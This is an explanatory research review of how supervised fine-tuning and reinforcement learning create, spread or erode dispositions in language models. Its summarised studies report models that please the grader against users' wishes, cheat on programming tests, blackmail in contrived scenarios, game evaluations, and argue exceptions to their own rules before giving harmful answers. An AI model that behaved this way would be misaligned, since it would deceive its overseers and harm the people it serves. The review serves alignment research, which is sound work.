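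A disposition to please the grader should be especially likely to grow, because almost any reward favours it. OpenAI tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of its reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained each checkpoint on synthetic documents describing which coding style various parties preferred, then measured whose preference it followed. The checkpoints often followed the grader's preference, even against the explicit wishes of users or developers, and later checkpoints generally did so more. Their preference for other authorities stayed close to zero.

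Cheating on a timed programming task should also have a selective advantage, which makes it harder to explain why Gemini's SFT-only and production models cheated at similar rates. Perhaps Gemini's RL environments had few loopholes, or the SFT data already contained habits that an earlier model had learned in RL. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A reward can also amplify a trait that it doesn't favour. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a theoretical analysis from the alignment research group Geodesic, uses a policy that starts with three motivations. One usually fails the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Training widens the lead of the more common of these two, as it does with any two equally successful strategies.

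The growth law shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model solves 10% of its tasks at the start, with an aligned motivation behind 60% of those successes and a misaligned one behind the other 40%. By the time the model solves 95% of tasks, the aligned motivation is behind about 86% of its successes, and at 99% it is behind about 92%. If the starting shares were reversed, the misaligned motivation would reach those same levels, and the reward curve would be identical. RL would greatly change how common each motivation was, but the model's state before RL would determine which one gained share.

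With few rollouts per update, early luck can also make a behaviour that starts out slightly less common become the dominant one. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. It proposes testing this directly by seeding a task-irrelevant trait, such as calling bugs "goblins", at different rates before RL and measuring how common it is afterwards.

### SFT and RL on the same tasks

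SFT and RL usually use different data and come at different points in training, so comparing the two stages can't show which method changes a model more. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in timing. They took four small models that their developers had already aligned and trained copies on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or GRPO. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment for each model, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept shutdown, which gave 60 comparisons with the original models.

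| Result | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original, within five points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Undecided | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

After SFT, about as many measures improved (28) as got worse (30). The changes also began early. When Qwen2.5-3B learned mathematics through SFT, its instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested and by 11.8 points at the end. Stopping SFT early would therefore have prevented only part of the loss.

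All three changes after RL occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but more willing to answer questions about things that don't exist. RL on mathematics and code can thus alter traits that its reward doesn't measure, though it rarely did so here.

Part of RL's advantage may come from a KL penalty, which Elcock and colleagues used in RL but not in their ordinary SFT. When they added the penalty to SFT for two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. This average covers a more detailed set of measures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.53 points for RL. The penalty also reduced the improvements from SFT.

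Another likely reason is that the answers used in RL already have the model's own style and character. But the models were small and were trained with RL on only two subjects, so the result may not extend to runs as large as Beam's, which generated more than 100 million rollouts.

### Removing the examples but not the trait

Deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait does not always remove the trait from the model. Deletion worked well against cheating in Countdown-Code, but it often fails for broader traits.

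Rosser and Lee tested the effect of removing training examples linked to particular habits, using a simplified version of Olmo 3's SFT with 25,000 examples and a small set of trainable weights. They studied seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each habit, using several methods that ranged from a language model judge to gradient-based estimates. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

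For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

Filtering by rank did work in a control experiment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Without filtering, 18.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Removing half of the data at random lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest lowered it to zero. Filtering can therefore remove a trait that comes from an identifiable part of the data.

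Most of the seven habits seem to have come from somewhere other than the SFT data. Training on programming problems alone still brought out a liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character that included these habits before SFT, and that almost any assistant-like data brings it out. Refusals were the exception. Filtering reduced them, and programming data alone didn't produce them, but adding back the examples most closely linked to them did.

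The simplified training limits how far these results apply. The model gave usable answers in 49% of the tests, compared with 98% for the official SFT version, so some differences between habits may reflect how well each copy had learned to give usable answers.

### Seven explanations and a better remedy

In a follow-up to its Gemini study, Google DeepMind examined seven possible reasons why filtering failed. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing distress when users repeatedly call it wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Olmo 3 showed little of any of these traits after its SFT, though it may have been too weak to plan blackmail.

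The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, varying which models wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which models wrote the answers.

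| Why a trait might survive filtering | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Even unrelated answers carry traits between models with the same initial weights (*subliminal learning*) | Unlikely, because the two Gemini models had different initial weights |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
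| The remaining answers still imply a character with the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, or push the model towards it | Possible for distress, but not the cause of the other two |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for date doubts and blackmail |

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible for these behaviours. Only 734 of the 10,000 prompts led either model to mention a date. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini wrote the answers to these prompts and Olmo's data supplied the rest, but not when the researchers swapped the two sources. Yet when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the model doubted the date almost as often as before. The results for blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts.

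Deleting the examples left the model with no guidance on such prompts, so it inferred how to respond from the other answers. Replacing the examples showed it what to do. The source of the blackmail was harder to trace than the source of the date doubts, because many different subsets of Gemini's answers could produce it. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail.

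A developer who wants to remove a trait should therefore try rewriting the relevant answers with a model that lacks it, rather than just deleting them. If no such model exists, the developer could use RL to create one. SFT on that model's answers would then pass the change on to the next model, as it did with Beam's refusals to guess, before the next model's own RL began.

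## Does a trained disposition survive RL that rewards the opposite?

After a developer trains a good disposition into a model, later RL can reward it, reward the opposite or do neither. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) use the term *opposing RL* for training that rewards breaking a rule the model learned earlier. A developer can do this by accident, for example by training an honest model on programming problems whose tests are easy to cheat. Most reports of lasting good behaviour come from later training that supported the disposition or left it alone, as Gemini's later training apparently did with most of its safety traits. These reports are therefore weak evidence about how a disposition fares under opposing RL.

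### Putting a disposition in place

*Character training* teaches a model the values and rules in a written description of its character, often called a constitution or a model spec. Many recipes begin with *alignment midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which the model learns to predict reports, articles, stories and other documents about those values and rules. SFT then teaches the assistant to act on them in conversation.

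*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this sequence. The researchers tested Claude by giving it a fictional job and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

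SFT alone also helped, but how much depended heavily on the demonstrations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
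| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on a small set of advice examples worked as well as training on a much larger set of near-copies of the test, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting a temptation. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the constitution, and when the researchers skipped that step, the failure rate rose to 19%.

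Model Spec Midtraining, a related method, also trains on documents about a model's principles before fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the released models on similar scenarios and came close to the published figures:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
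| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The method is supposed to do more than add two separate effects. Documents should change what the model learns from the fine-tuning that follows. Baines and colleagues checked this with documents that linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to support for America, followed by fine-tuning that taught the liking. They calculated

interaction = both − fine-tuning only − documents only + neither

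where each term is how strongly the model then favoured affordability or America in general. A positive value means that the documents and the fine-tuning achieved more together than their separate effects would predict. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of 12 cases and marginally so in one. The model with the strongest result for affordability showed none for America. Documents can therefore steer what a model learns from fine-tuning, but not dependably.

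RL can also create a disposition. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary RL data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a copy given the same amount of ordinary RL. When all the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Rewarding general helpfulness on the original, more varied conversations brought no significant gains, so the improvement came from rewarding the traits, not from the topics.

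### Later training that supports or ignores the disposition

To test whether the effect of their documents would last through RL, Kutasov and colleagues ran the same RL on four versions of a small Claude model, three with the documents and one without. The versions with the documents stayed ahead throughout. But the RL environments rewarded harmlessness, so they supported the disposition, and the version without documents improved too. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

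OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test with neutral RL. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that misbehave. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

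On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In most conversation tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the one without. In agent tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model and so help it learn good behaviour from RL. The agent results don't prove that RL erased a disposition, because the documents may never have created one that affected agent tasks.

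Unrelated SFT can weaken a disposition quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion towards animals. The trained model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary SFT on other subjects. Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, also report that post-training weakens compassion learned from documents, and that the size of the effect varies by domain.

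Such data may be less neutral than they look, because thousands of competent answers that never mention animals teach the model to imitate an assistant with no particular concern for them. Baines and colleagues found a similar loss with "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. Their documents covered all eight, but the fine-tuning examples used only four. The table shows how often models followed the other four rules in problems designed to call for them.

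| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B | 75% | 68% | 50% |

No example contradicted the missing rules, but every example showed a program that worked without them. RL did not have this effect in a related test. A version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma that rarely followed any of the rules at first was briefly fine-tuned and then trained with RL on programs. Its use of the four missing rules rose during RL and levelled off near 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

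In another setting, neutral RL removed most of the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping office in which the model assigns crews to trading runs. It could follow a Charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and fairness and ignores price, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained a Gemma model on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, then trained it with SFT or RL on problems where both rules gave the same answer, and tested it on problems where the rules disagreed. With SFT, the model followed the Charter 34 percentage points more often than a copy trained without the documents. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only eight points, and both copies mostly chose the cheapest crew.

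The reward favoured neither rule, but the profit rule was easier to apply because finding the lowest price takes a single comparison, while the Charter requires several checks in a fixed order. A model that has to answer immediately probably gets more of the practice problems right by comparing prices, which gives the profit rule a selective advantage. This would also explain why the documents' influence fell only slightly when the model could reason before answering. Testing whether RL is neutral towards a disposition therefore requires measuring how well the model performs when it acts on that disposition.

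Some dispositions survive neutral RL. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that training against scheming lost only a little of its effect during later RL for capabilities.

### When helpfulness competes with safety

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied safety training followed by helpfulness training that partly conflicted with it. The tasks gave an agent simulated tools and often an incomplete request, such as a request to increase a patient's medication that didn't state the new dose. One model guessed a dose before safety training but asked for the dose afterwards.

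Plaut trained four open models for safety and then for helpfulness, using DPO on fixed pairs of responses. The share of the safety gain that remained was

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

This averaged 84%. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, leaving 4% or 11% of it, depending on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model.

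The choice of training pairs may explain much of this difference. Another model scored each response from 0 to 3 on both qualities. Plaut lists the typical scores:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Refuses entirely | 3 | 0 |

Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on the quality being trained. With these typical scores, safety training includes pairs that favour offering options over acting unsafely, but helpfulness training includes none that favour the reverse, because the two responses differ by only one point in helpfulness. Helpfulness training mainly teaches the model not to refuse, and the model can learn this without becoming reckless. The later training therefore conflicted less with safety than its name suggests. Plaut also acknowledges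 that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective in general. And because DPO used a fixed dataset, the models could not discover that an unsafe shortcut earned more, as they could in RL.

### A few demonstrations of the opposite

Baines and colleagues also used the shipping office to test directly what happens when training examples conflict with a learned disposition. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 assignments where the Charter and the lowest price agreed. The model followed the Charter in 90% of the test cases where the two disagreed. This rate fell to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) instead showed the dispatcher choosing the cheapest crew against the Charter. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment, where a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 46% when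 2% of the examples favoured the Charter.

The conflict was larger than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both rules and gave the model no reason to prefer either. Every example that distinguished the rules favoured the same one. In the strict Bayesian version of the persona view, a few such examples could outweigh a strong initial belief about the dispatcher's character, however many ambiguous examples there were.

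The conflicting examples also made the model follow the Charter less often as the extra cost of doing so rose. Without them, the rate stayed about the same as the cost rose.

A disposition should resist change more when some of the training examples support it. In their version of Model Spec Midtraining, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good demonstrations with bad ones. Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of the scenarios with no bad demonstrations and 31% when they made up 2% of the data. At 20%, it misbehaved as often as the original model, in 67% of scenarios. Without the midtraining documents, it misbehaved 44% of the time with no bad demonstrations and 65% with 2%. The documents therefore still made a large difference at 2%, although the model had become much less safe. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were bad.

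In these experiments the bad behaviour came from demonstrations, whereas in opposing RL it comes from the model's own attempts.

### RL that rewards breaking a rule

Khursheed and colleagues gave the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model didn't prefer those cheeses or favour America, so it was easy to see whether the training had worked.

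Character training had three stages:

1. The model learned from documents that described the rules in many settings.
2. It answered questions with the constitution in its prompt and instructions to consider it while reasoning. SFT on the answers that followed the constitution, with the constitution and instructions removed, then taught the model to behave the same way without them.
3. It went through 60 updates of GRPO, in which another model rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

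The finished models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They answered fewer disguised harmful requests than the original model and scored about the same on science and instruction following. But on a set of scenarios much like Anthropic's, two of the three character-trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original. On an honesty test, the rate of lying fell after SFT but returned almost to its starting level during RL.

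The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in one disguise. They also included each request in its plain form and penalised harmful answers to it. On new requests in the same disguise, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 updates. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they had caught up with the original model by update 120.

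At update 60, character training appeared to give 22 percentage points of protection, but this lead was temporary, as the growth law predicts. Under the plain gradient, halving a behaviour's starting rate from 8% to 4% nearly doubles the time it needs to reach 50%, from 16 units to 30, but doesn't change where training ends. Character training lowered the starting rate, and nothing in the result suggests that it did more than that.

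Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without the rule against harm. This training slowed opposing RL about as much, so the rule wasn't responsible for the delay either. General effects of the training, such as practice in giving careful answers, could have produced it.

Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution helped more but didn't stop the change. In some runs, the judge that enforced the constitution also scored responses to some of the other prompts, and the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests after 120 updates. A policy can learn a separate response for each kind of prompt it recognises, as the arithmetic model did with forward and backward reasoning. It can therefore be rewarded both for behaving well on plain requests and for behaving badly on disguised ones. The models kept refusing plain harmful requests, but this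 isn't evidence that the character training survived, because the opposing RL also rewarded those refusals.

The other form of opposing RL used programming environments in which the model could cheat. The researchers measured cheating on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training tokens, did not reduce the cheating.

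In this case, RL may have had little to undo. Before the opposing RL began, the character-trained models already cheated about as often as the original model on a harder set of software problems. They had learned not to game an evaluation in single conversations, and the extra questions about the constitution were also single conversations. Rewarding honest work in the programming environments might have had more effect.

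The experiments were deliberately harsh. Half of the prompts in the first kind of RL carried the disguise, and every environment in the second could be cheated. They also used only one model family at one size, with small sets of trainable weights and a single character-training run for each constitution. A larger model with more thorough character training might keep its disposition for longer. Still, the result shows that character training does not reliably prevent a model from learning what RL rewards.

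### What lasts outside the rewarded behaviour

Character training worked better on tasks unlike those in the opposing RL. One test used short writing tasks with easily exploited marking schemes. For example, a thank-you note was scored by counting words like "grateful". After RL on the programming environments, the character-trained models exploited these schemes about half as often as the original model after the same RL. After RL on disguised requests, lying rose in the original model but barely rose in the character-trained ones.

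Of the two harmless preferences, the liking for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later RL did not oppose the constitution and even when the constitution judge continued to reward that preference. Both preferences came from the same training, so whether one trait survives is a poor guide to whether another will. Opposing RL also had some wider harmful effects. After the RL on disguised requests, every model took harmful actions more often in the agent scenarios.

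Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar difference between the trained behaviour and their model's other behaviours. They fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a version from before any RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Version before RL | After RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
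| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

RL on beneficial traits did little to stop the model from learning the behaviour that the new data taught directly, but it did much more to keep that behaviour from spreading to other subjects. However, the harmful training was imitation, so the model was never rewarded for its own bad advice.

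The comparison also can't show that the beneficial rewards were responsible, because the baseline had been through no RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a large amount of any RL might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Another experiment in the paper used a baseline with an equal amount of RL. When the models were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for careful advice. This is evidence that the beneficial rewards had an effect beyond that of RL in general, but resisting a prompt is easier than resisting further training, which changes the weights.

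### Keeping the rule and finding an exception

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models produced arguments that their rules didn't apply, for example because a crime involved no violence. They had therefore not simply forgotten the rules. The original model produced such arguments before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not make the character-trained models refuse again.

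The way RL assigns credit probably contributed to this. The reward depended only on the answer, but an update strengthens every token in a successful rollout, including the reasoning. A character-trained model has learned to recall its rules before it answers, and when it does give a harmful answer, it has usually found an exception first. RL therefore strengthens the search for exceptions along with the answer, which is the hitchhiking described earlier. Reminding the model of its rules then helps little, because it has learned to look for an exception after recalling them.

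Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model defends a rule better when it has also learned the reason for it, and found little difference. They compared three versions of the constitution. One listed the rules without reasons, one stated that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from the interests of America. Before opposing RL, the models explained their choices differently, as intended. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued around the rule against harm about equally often.

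Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons made a large difference, but they measured behaviour in new situations where misbehaving wasn't rewarded. A reason can help a model work out what a rule means in an unfamiliar case but still have little effect after the model has been rewarded hundreds of times for breaking the rule. National advantage is also an unusual reason to avoid harm, and a reason more closely connected to the people at risk might have withstood the RL better.

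Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap between knowing a rule and following it. When their RL-trained dispatcher reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. In conversation, the model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time showed about equal knowledge of it and endorsed it about equally. The documents that described reward hacking as acceptable had likewise changed a model's statements about cheating without preventing later misalignment. Asking a model about its principles after RL is therefore a poor test of whether it still acts on them.
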